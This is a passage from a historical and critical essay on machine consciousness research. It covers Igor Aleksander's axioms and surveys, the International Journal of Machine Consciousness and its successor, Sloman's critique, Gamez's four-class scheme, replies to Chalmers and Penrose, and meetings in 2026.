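Chella's editorial post at IJMC is the best documented. Manzotti lists himself as associate editor in 2013, although he calls the journal the "International Journal of Artificial Consciousness", presumably by mistake. Aleksander wrote for the journal again in 2010, 2012 and 2013, but there is no comparable evidence that he or Holland held an editorial post there.

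Aleksander did hold a post at another new journal, *Cognitive Computation*, which Springer launched in the same year. In his introduction to the first issue, Amir Hussain of the University of Stirling named Aleksander Honorary Editor-in-Chief and Taylor chair of the advisory board (Hussain, 2009). Aleksander also wrote one of the issue's three keynote papers, a guide to machine consciousness. The journal covered natural and artificial cognition in general, from perception to language, and consciousness was only one of its topics. Aleksander's title was also more an honour than a job, and Hussain was the one who wrote the introduction and described the selection of papers.

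IJMC gave the meetings a regular outlet. AISB held another symposium, "Machine Consciousness 2011: Self, Integration and Explanation", at the University of York in April 2011. Its call for papers, reproduced in Moral Machines' *SECOND Call For Papers* (2010), invited work on topics including information integration and the ethics of machine consciousness. IJMC later published selected papers in a special issue, as Conscious Robots reported.

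Aleksander and Mike Beaton presented a paper at York on the integrated information theory that Giulio Tononi had outlined at Cold Spring Harbor. Laub, in *Impressions and Links from AISB 2011*, recorded that they accepted Tononi's intuitions that conscious states are informative and unified, but thought he had left something out. They argued that conscious information is always about the world and that consciousness involves interacting with it. What a person knows may depend on body and surroundings, so that nobody could decode it from the state of the brain alone. The amount of information would then depend both on integration inside the brain and on how well the person is integrated with the world through the senses.

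If they were right, a calculation confined to the brain would miss part of what matters. Dreams are an obvious difficulty, because a dreamer can have vivid experiences while largely cut off from the surroundings. Aleksander's axiom of imagination allows for experience without current input, so he could reply that dreams draw on earlier contact with the world. But that reply weakens the claim, because a brain would then need to have interacted with the world only before the experience, not during it.

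Laub also recalled a conversation in which Aleksander compared "machine consciousness" with "computer memory". Aleksander said that in the 1960s and 1970s the word "memory" had made people uneasy, and grant applicants had to write "storage" instead. People came to accept "memory" for a device that stores and retrieves data, whether or not it remembers anything in the human sense. If "machine consciousness" became acceptable in the same way, nobody could infer from the name whether the machines had experiences.

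### Sloman's alternative

The most direct challenge to the field appeared in its own journal. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, wrote the target article for the June 2010 issue, "An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness". Sloman (2010) argued that many debates about consciousness seem endless because the participants are confused about what they are debating. Technical terms had not cleared up the confusion, because different authors used "phenomenal consciousness" and "access consciousness" in different ways and most assumed the meaning was clear.

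As a remedy, Sloman proposed studying many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, instead of concentrating on adult humans. According to the abstract in Conscious Robots' *Third Issue of the IJMC*, researchers would need to map the requirements that different minds have to meet, the possible designs, and the complex relations between the two. Sloman thought that anyone who tried to model a single phenomenon, such as vision, emotion or consciousness, outside this framework would end up confused. Legg's *Commentary on "An alternative to working on machine consciousness"* (2009) quotes his proposal to replace "consciousness" with "more precise and varied architecture-based concepts".

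Sloman also proposed a test for any theory of the human mind. The theory should support one general design for a system that learns and develops, and different copies of that system should be able to reach opposing philosophical views of consciousness. One copy might become a functionalist, another might think consciousness an insoluble mystery, and a third might dismiss the question as incoherent. People reach all these views with much the same kind of brain, so a theory of their minds should explain how. Sloman said that no existing design came close to passing. A design that passed would help explain why people find consciousness puzzling, but it would not show which view was right.

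Aleksander's programme was open to part of this criticism, because he derived the axioms from his own introspection and so started from an adult human mind. But he shared Sloman's distrust of the word "consciousness". His slides from 2004 included the warning "Beware of Words!" and quoted William James, who had called consciousness "the name of a non-entity". He meant the axioms to replace the word with several mechanisms, which is roughly what Sloman recommended.

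Aleksander's four-page reply was titled "Does Sloman Criticise Sloman?", which suggests that he turned the criticism back on Sloman. He had some grounds for doing so, because his 2004 survey had included Sloman among the researchers working on conscious machines, citing Sloman and Chrisley's article in Holland's special issue.

Eleven other people commented, including Taylor, Sanz and Drew McDermott. Sloman wrote that the commentaries made him realise how many of his assumptions were unclear or not widely accepted. He added a response of about forty pages and a background paper of more than fifty. The debate over whether machine consciousness should be a separate pursuit took up most of an issue of Chella's journal.

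### The successor journal and the meetings of 2026

IJMC stopped publishing in 2014, after six volumes. World Scientific revived it in 2020 as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, continuing the numbering with volume 7. The journal's *Aims & Scope* invites work on machines that show "functional consciousness", a phrase that leaves felt experience aside. It also gives ethics a prominent place.

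World Scientific's *Editorial Board* lists Chella as editor-in-chief and Ryota Kanai as a board member, but another listing names Kanai as editor-in-chief. Manzotti, Haikonen and David Gamez are also on the board, and Chrisley and David Chalmers are advisers. *Riccardo Manzotti*, published by his university, IULM, also calls him the journal's executive editor. Neither Aleksander nor Holland is on the publisher's list.

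Researchers are also meeting under the old name again. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence included "Machine Consciousness: Integrating Theory, Technology, and Philosophy", run by the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), among its spring symposia in Burlingame, California, from 7 to 9 April 2026 (AAAI, 2026). *AAAI Symposium on Machine Consciousness*, an attendee's account, describes a discussion that kept returning to the lack of any agreed definition or measure of consciousness. In his keynote, the AI researcher Joscha Bach proposed working from an operational definition, by which a system is very likely conscious if it expresses certain features that conscious beings express. His proposal goes further than the engineering approach of 2005, whose supporters counted such a system as a success without claiming to know whether it was conscious.

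The institute advertised a second conference for 29 to 31 May in Berkeley, twenty-five years after the workshop at Cold Spring Harbor. CIMC's *MC0001* called it "The Founding Assembly for Machine Consciousness Research" and described it as the first coordinated conference on how to build conscious systems "under a computational paradigm". Even with that qualification, the claim to be first is doubtful, given what researchers had presented at Hatfield in 2005 and Helsinki in 2008.

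Some of the earlier organisers also planned a symposium on AI, consciousness and ethics for July 2026, at the University of Sussex. Torrance was its chair, and Chella and Clowes were on the committee. In the introduction that AISB published with the provisional programme, Torrance wrote that machine consciousness had been active as a subfield of AI for over two decades. In support, he cited Holland's 2003 special issue and the one he had edited with Clowes and Chrisley in 2007.

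## The review articles in which Aleksander described the field

Aleksander also described the field for outsiders in a series of surveys, beginning with his 2004 tutorial at Stirling. He wrote the entry "Machine Consciousness" for the online encyclopaedia Scholarpedia (2008), a longer version for the journal *Synthesis Philosophica* (2007), and a guide for newcomers in *Cognitive Computation* (2009). Imperial College London's page *Emeritus Professor Igor Aleksander* also lists a chapter in the 2017 edition of *The Blackwell Companion to Consciousness*. Another Imperial page adds two more reviews, one with Helen Morton (2008) and one with David Gamez (2011). In his mid-eighties he returned to the subject in *From Turing to Conscious Machines* (Aleksander, 2022), an article for a special issue on Alan Turing as a philosopher.

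### The definition and the two aims

In the 2007 article, Aleksander defined machine consciousness as an attempt to understand consciousness "using the methods and laws of informational machines", by which he meant both programmed computers and neural networks. That aim is scientific, but at the end of the article he added the practical aim of helping to design autonomous systems that need "a non-living form of consciousness" to act correctly in a complex world.

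Aleksander had given much the same two aims in 2004, but with the practical one first. In 2009 he kept the scientific aim first and made the second more ambitious. Researchers were to examine whether informational machines could be conscious and what benefit this might bring. By 2022 he was asking whether a machine could think, and argued that it would have to be conscious to do so. He called a machine "M-conscious" if it was conscious in a machine's way and shared with living things a certain relationship between neural machinery, mental states and thought.

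A system can meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. A robot that explored Mars competently would meet the practical aim even if it felt nothing, and scientists could learn something about human consciousness from a model that did no useful work.

### Behaving consciously and depicting a world

In his 2004 slides, Aleksander drew a spectrum from "functional" to "material". Researchers at the functional end asked what it is to behave in a conscious way, and those at the material end asked which mechanisms are essential for being conscious. He introduced Stan Franklin, Murray Shanahan, Aaron Sloman, Ricardo Sanz and Rodney Cotterill, and then himself, as "Igor". He called his own view material, and on the slide about himself he wrote "Phenomenology?"

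By 2007 Aleksander had dropped the question mark and replaced "material" with "phenomenological" as the opposite of "functional". In functional work, researchers write programs whose outward behaviour leads an observer to attribute consciousness to the machine. In phenomenological work, they build fine-grained neural networks whose inner states depict a world.

The new word, "phenomenal", is easy to misunderstand. In 2009 Aleksander defined a phenomenal state as one that is responsible for a system's behaviour "by reflecting the properties of the real world". A machine might represent a room in great detail without feeling anything, so it could have phenomenal states in this sense but lack phenomenal consciousness in Ned Block's sense.

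Aleksander explained in the same article how a network acquires such states. His artificial neurons are "weightless", meaning each stores a lookup table instead of adjusting the strength of its connections. The neuron learns to output 0 or 1 for particular patterns of 0s and 1s. When it receives a new pattern, it gives the output it learned for the pattern that differs in the fewest digits. Suppose a neuron with four inputs has learned to output 0 for 0000 and 1 for 1111. It will output 1 for 1110, which differs from 1111 in one digit and from 0000 in three. It will output 0 or 1 at random for 1100, which is equally far from both.

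He used the iconic learning he had developed for Magnus to train a network of 144 by 144 such neurons on pictures of Betty, a crow at Oxford that made a tool to get food out of a jar. When he showed the network a bendable rod and a jar with a food canister in it, the network ran through stored pictures of the solution. When the jar was empty, the network ran through a different sequence, for taking no action.

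Aleksander called this network only "quasi-phenomenal" because it represented the scene from an onlooker's point of view and did not attempt to explain first-person experience. He turned to his axioms, especially the axiom of presence, to supply what was missing. Locking the machine's images to its own movements gives it a point of view in a geometrical sense, but does not show that it experiences anything from that point of view.

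White (2016) discusses a claim by the philosopher Piotr Boltuc that makes the division harder to defend. Boltuc holds that a purely functional mechanism could in principle perform every function that people attribute to phenomenal consciousness. If he is right, Aleksander's depictive states are functional too, because Aleksander identifies them by what they represent and how they guide behaviour. His division would then separate two styles of engineering, and whether either produces felt experience would remain an open question.

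Aleksander gradually turned the spectrum into something closer to a ranking. In 2004 he placed everyone on it within a single "conscious machines paradigm". In 2009 he reported "a growing belief" that researchers using entirely functional methods had to explain in what sense their models contained a phenomenal world, or their work would not count as contributing to the field's aims. In 2022 he wrote that people could attribute consciousness to algorithmic systems but could not formally justify doing so, whereas machines of the kind he built could be M-conscious.

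Aleksander therefore had a stake in the field he was describing, and his own work benefited from the description. In the 2007 article, the section headed "Phenomenal Virtual Machines" discusses only his work.

### Four systems in two schemes

Gamez had put a different classification online in June 2007, some months before Aleksander finished his article. He divided the field into four areas according to what researchers were trying to produce:

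- **Behaviour (MC1):** machines that behave outwardly in ways associated with consciousness.
- **Cognition (MC2):** machines with cognitive features associated with consciousness, such as imagination and emotion.
- **Architecture (MC3):** machines with a structure that some theory claims is a cause or correlate of human consciousness.
- **Felt experience (MC4):** machines that are phenomenally conscious.

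One system can belong to several classes, but belonging to one does not guarantee belonging to another. For example, a large lookup table might produce the right behaviour without belonging to any of the other classes. Gamez also pointed out that simulated fear may be very different from real fear, just as a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold.

The table places four systems in both schemes. Aleksander did not label every system himself, so his column partly applies the criteria he gave.

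| System | Aleksander's division | Gamez's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin's IDA | Functional | Behaviour, cognition and architecture |
| Holland's CRONOS | Unclear | Cognition, architecture and felt experience |
| Haikonen's networks | Phenomenological | All four, if he could build the system |
| Aleksander's own models | Phenomenological | Cognition and architecture, with potential for felt experience |

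Aleksander classed IDA, which assigned US Navy sailors to new jobs, as functional because its users see it do something that normally takes conscious deliberation. According to the 2014 essay on Robohub, users felt it was conscious of the sailors' needs. Gamez looked inside IDA, at its global workspace and its counterparts of emotions, such as guilt when a sailor's orders are late. Aleksander's label would fit a simple chatbot equally well, so it doesn't show that Franklin had built a theory of consciousness into IDA, whereas Gamez's classes do. They also leave open whether IDA had felt experience, as did Franklin, who thought it unlikely but did not entirely rule it out.

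CRONOS doesn't fit well into Aleksander's division between functional and phenomenal work, because the division depends on both what a machine represents and how engineers build it. The robot's internal model, SIMNOS, represents a world with the robot in it, which is what Aleksander wanted from a phenomenal state. But SIMNOS is a physics simulation, and he associated conventional programming with functional work.

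Gamez's label for CRONOS has a different weakness, because it covers two separate lines of research. Holland wanted the robot to try out actions on SIMNOS before carrying them out. Gamez, who also worked on the project, was developing a network of simulated neurons to control the robot's eye movements. When the network encountered an object it had learned to treat as negative, it blocked sensory input and signals to the muscles, then explored other movements internally until it found one with a positive value. The three classes alone don't show which line was supposed to produce felt experience.

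Pentti Haikonen's design, which he was developing at Nokia, processes sights, sounds and touches in separate neural modules with many connections between them. It includes a counterpart of pain that makes the machine withdraw and redirects its attention. Haikonen proposed that a percept becomes conscious when the modules cooperate and focus on the same thing. Gamez put the design in all four classes, provided Haikonen could build it, and said it was unclear how much he had completed. Gamez classified projects by their ambitions as well as their results, so the number of classes a project belongs to doesn't measure its progress. Haikonen's unfinished design belongs to more classes than IDA, a working program.

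Gamez wrote that Aleksander's own models had the potential for felt experience "according to the axiomatic theory". That condition is important because a reader who doubts the axioms has no reason to expect any such experience. Aleksander's term "phenomenological" doesn't indicate a condition of this kind. Gamez's scheme is better for working out what a researcher is claiming, but Aleksander's is still useful to an engineer because it specifies what kind of state to build and where to look for it.

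### The hard problem, Penrose and the missing licence

Aleksander knew that critics would accuse engineers of solving only David Chalmers's "easy" problem. In 2007 he gave what he considered the main reply, which relies on virtual machines. The calculator on a computer screen, for example, is a virtual machine that has little in common physically with a pocket calculator, but one can describe the calculating in exactly the same terms. Aleksander suggested that sensations might also be virtual, so that researchers could discuss them in the language of information without tying them to any particular material.

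At most, this is a reply to people who think only living tissue can feel. The hard problem arises for any material. Explaining how a calculator gets its sums right leaves nothing more to explain about its calculating, but the same does not seem to hold for feeling.

In 2009 Aleksander accepted that machine consciousness researchers had to show how a machine's inner states "can become subjective". In 2022 he thought he could do this by drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. He argued that when a pin pricks a finger, what the person really feels is neurons firing. He concluded that a nervous system can produce feelings and that an artificial network might have similar states.

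But Chalmers accepts that brains produce feelings and asks why they do, whereas Aleksander assumes in his example that the firing is felt. Firing alone also cannot explain feeling, because much brain activity is unconscious. In 2007 Aleksander credited Chalmers with suggesting that a science of information might solve the hard problem, but in 2022 he wrote that Chalmers implied nobody could solve it.

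His position in 2004 was easier to defend. He agreed that nobody could answer the philosopher Thomas Nagel's question of what it is like to be a bat, and proposed asking instead what a bat's brain must do for the bat to know what it is like. Researchers can investigate that without solving the hard problem. Gamez was similarly modest, arguing that building models might improve people's understanding of consciousness, and that consciousness might emerge in a machine whose builders did not know why. Both points are reasons to continue the work even though they leave the hard problem unsolved.

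The second objection came from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that consciousness involves something no computation can do and depends on physical principles that are still largely unknown. In 2009 Aleksander called this a cultural objection. He traced it to Aristotle's view that logic and mathematics belong to a separate domain from the study of living things, and pointed to Penrose's remark that consciousness is too important for a computation to conjure up. He thought virtual machines had changed this, because they let researchers study something that isn't alive as if it were an organism.

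This reply doesn't engage with Penrose's argument. Penrose may have had cultural motives, but they don't affect whether his claim about what computation can achieve is true. Appealing to virtual machines doesn't help, because they are computations too. Preferring neural networks to ordinary programs, as Aleksander did, doesn't help either. An ordinary computer can simulate a network of lookup tables, so if Penrose is right about computers, he is also right about Aleksander's networks.

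Gamez had better answers to Penrose's theory. He found it far from convincing and cited its critics, and he added that even if it were true, engineers might be able to build a conscious machine that used the necessary physics, perhaps a quantum computer. Penrose allowed for such a device, although he thought it premature to say when anyone might build one.

In 2009 Aleksander asked what licence exists for calling a non-living thing conscious, and answered, "Clearly, no such license exists." He argued that engineers had to justify the word by pointing to some benefit for understanding or for practical applications, and that it was wrong to pretend that a machine was conscious in the way a living organism is. He also ruled out behaviour as proof, because a sequence of instructions could simulate any conscious behaviour. He proposed displaying a machine's inner states on a screen, so that people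 could compare them with what they find when they introspect.

This test has the same limit as the screen that displayed Magnus's states, but Aleksander now claimed less for the test than he had for the screen. In 1994 he had said that the builder could know directly what it was like to be Magnus.

With M-consciousness, Aleksander restates that admission by attributing to machines a kind of consciousness of their own. In the published peer review of *From Turing to Conscious Machines*, one referee called the account of how to implement consciousness "rather superficial" and objected that neural networks might not be conscious because they are not biological. Aleksander replied that he had introduced M-consciousness to show that a "consciousness-like property" could be useful in machines, and that its difference from biological consciousness helped explain both. He also agreed that machines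 were still a long way from feeling emotions. M-consciousness is therefore a much weaker claim than its name suggests, and it leaves the referee's question about felt experience unanswered.

### His place in other people's surveys

Gamez began his account of research projects with Aleksander's five axioms and called them "a useful starting point" for testing ideas and developing the field. He did not organise his survey around them or around the 2004 spectrum.

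He also reported that Shanahan had built a global workspace model with software from Aleksander's group and claimed that it respected all five axioms. This is good evidence that the axioms were useful to someone with a different theory, though Shanahan also worked at Imperial College. Shanahan's model drew on both functional and phenomenological theories, which undermines any simple division between them. Aleksander acknowledged this in 2009, when he described Shanahan as having moved the global workspace towards phenomenology.

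Researchers further away also acknowledged the axioms. Janusz Starzyk and Dilip Prasad began a 2011 article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* with what Conscious Entities (2012), a blog on the philosophy of mind, called "a tip of the hat" to them. They then complained that the field had no physical description of consciousness to build models on, and offered their own as a foundation instead of the axioms.

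In *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness* (2014), Gamez discussed a later hypothesis by Aleksander and Morton that conscious minds are structures of states that a network acquires through iconic learning. Gamez had already written a review with Aleksander by then, so his interest is weak evidence that Aleksander influenced people outside his own circle.

Aleksander's definition of the field and the way he divided it are harder to find in other people's work. In 2022 he referred readers to his own Scholarpedia entry and the 2008 review he wrote with colleagues for a description of machine consciousness. He also wrote that "such efforts", apparently including his early work with Morton, led to the 2001 workshop, although its organisers had said they were holding it because of new findings in neuroscience.

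*AI and Consciousness* (2026), a book manuscript by Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, surveys the subject without mentioning Aleksander. Its long reference list also omits Gamez, Franklin, Haikonen and Holland. Schwitzgebel does cite work published alongside theirs, including another chapter of the *Blackwell Companion* and an article by Stevan Harnad from the special issue in which Aleksander and Barry Dunmall set out the axioms. He also cites Baars, Tononi, Dehaene, Chalmers and Block, all of whom spoke at Cold Spring Harbor. One manuscript can't show how well Aleksander is remembered, but this one suggests that the theorists of consciousness are better remembered than the engineers who built early models of it.

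Schwitzgebel's argument also bears on Aleksander's method. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including unity, subjectivity and being about something, and argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can establish which of them are. Aleksander obtained his axioms by introspection. One of them is that people are conscious only of what they attend to. Schwitzgebel had asked in an earlier paper whether people feel their feet in their shoes constantly or only when they pay attention to the feeling. Someone who thinks they faintly feel their shoes all day will reject the axiom, and Aleksander could not refute them by introspecting again.
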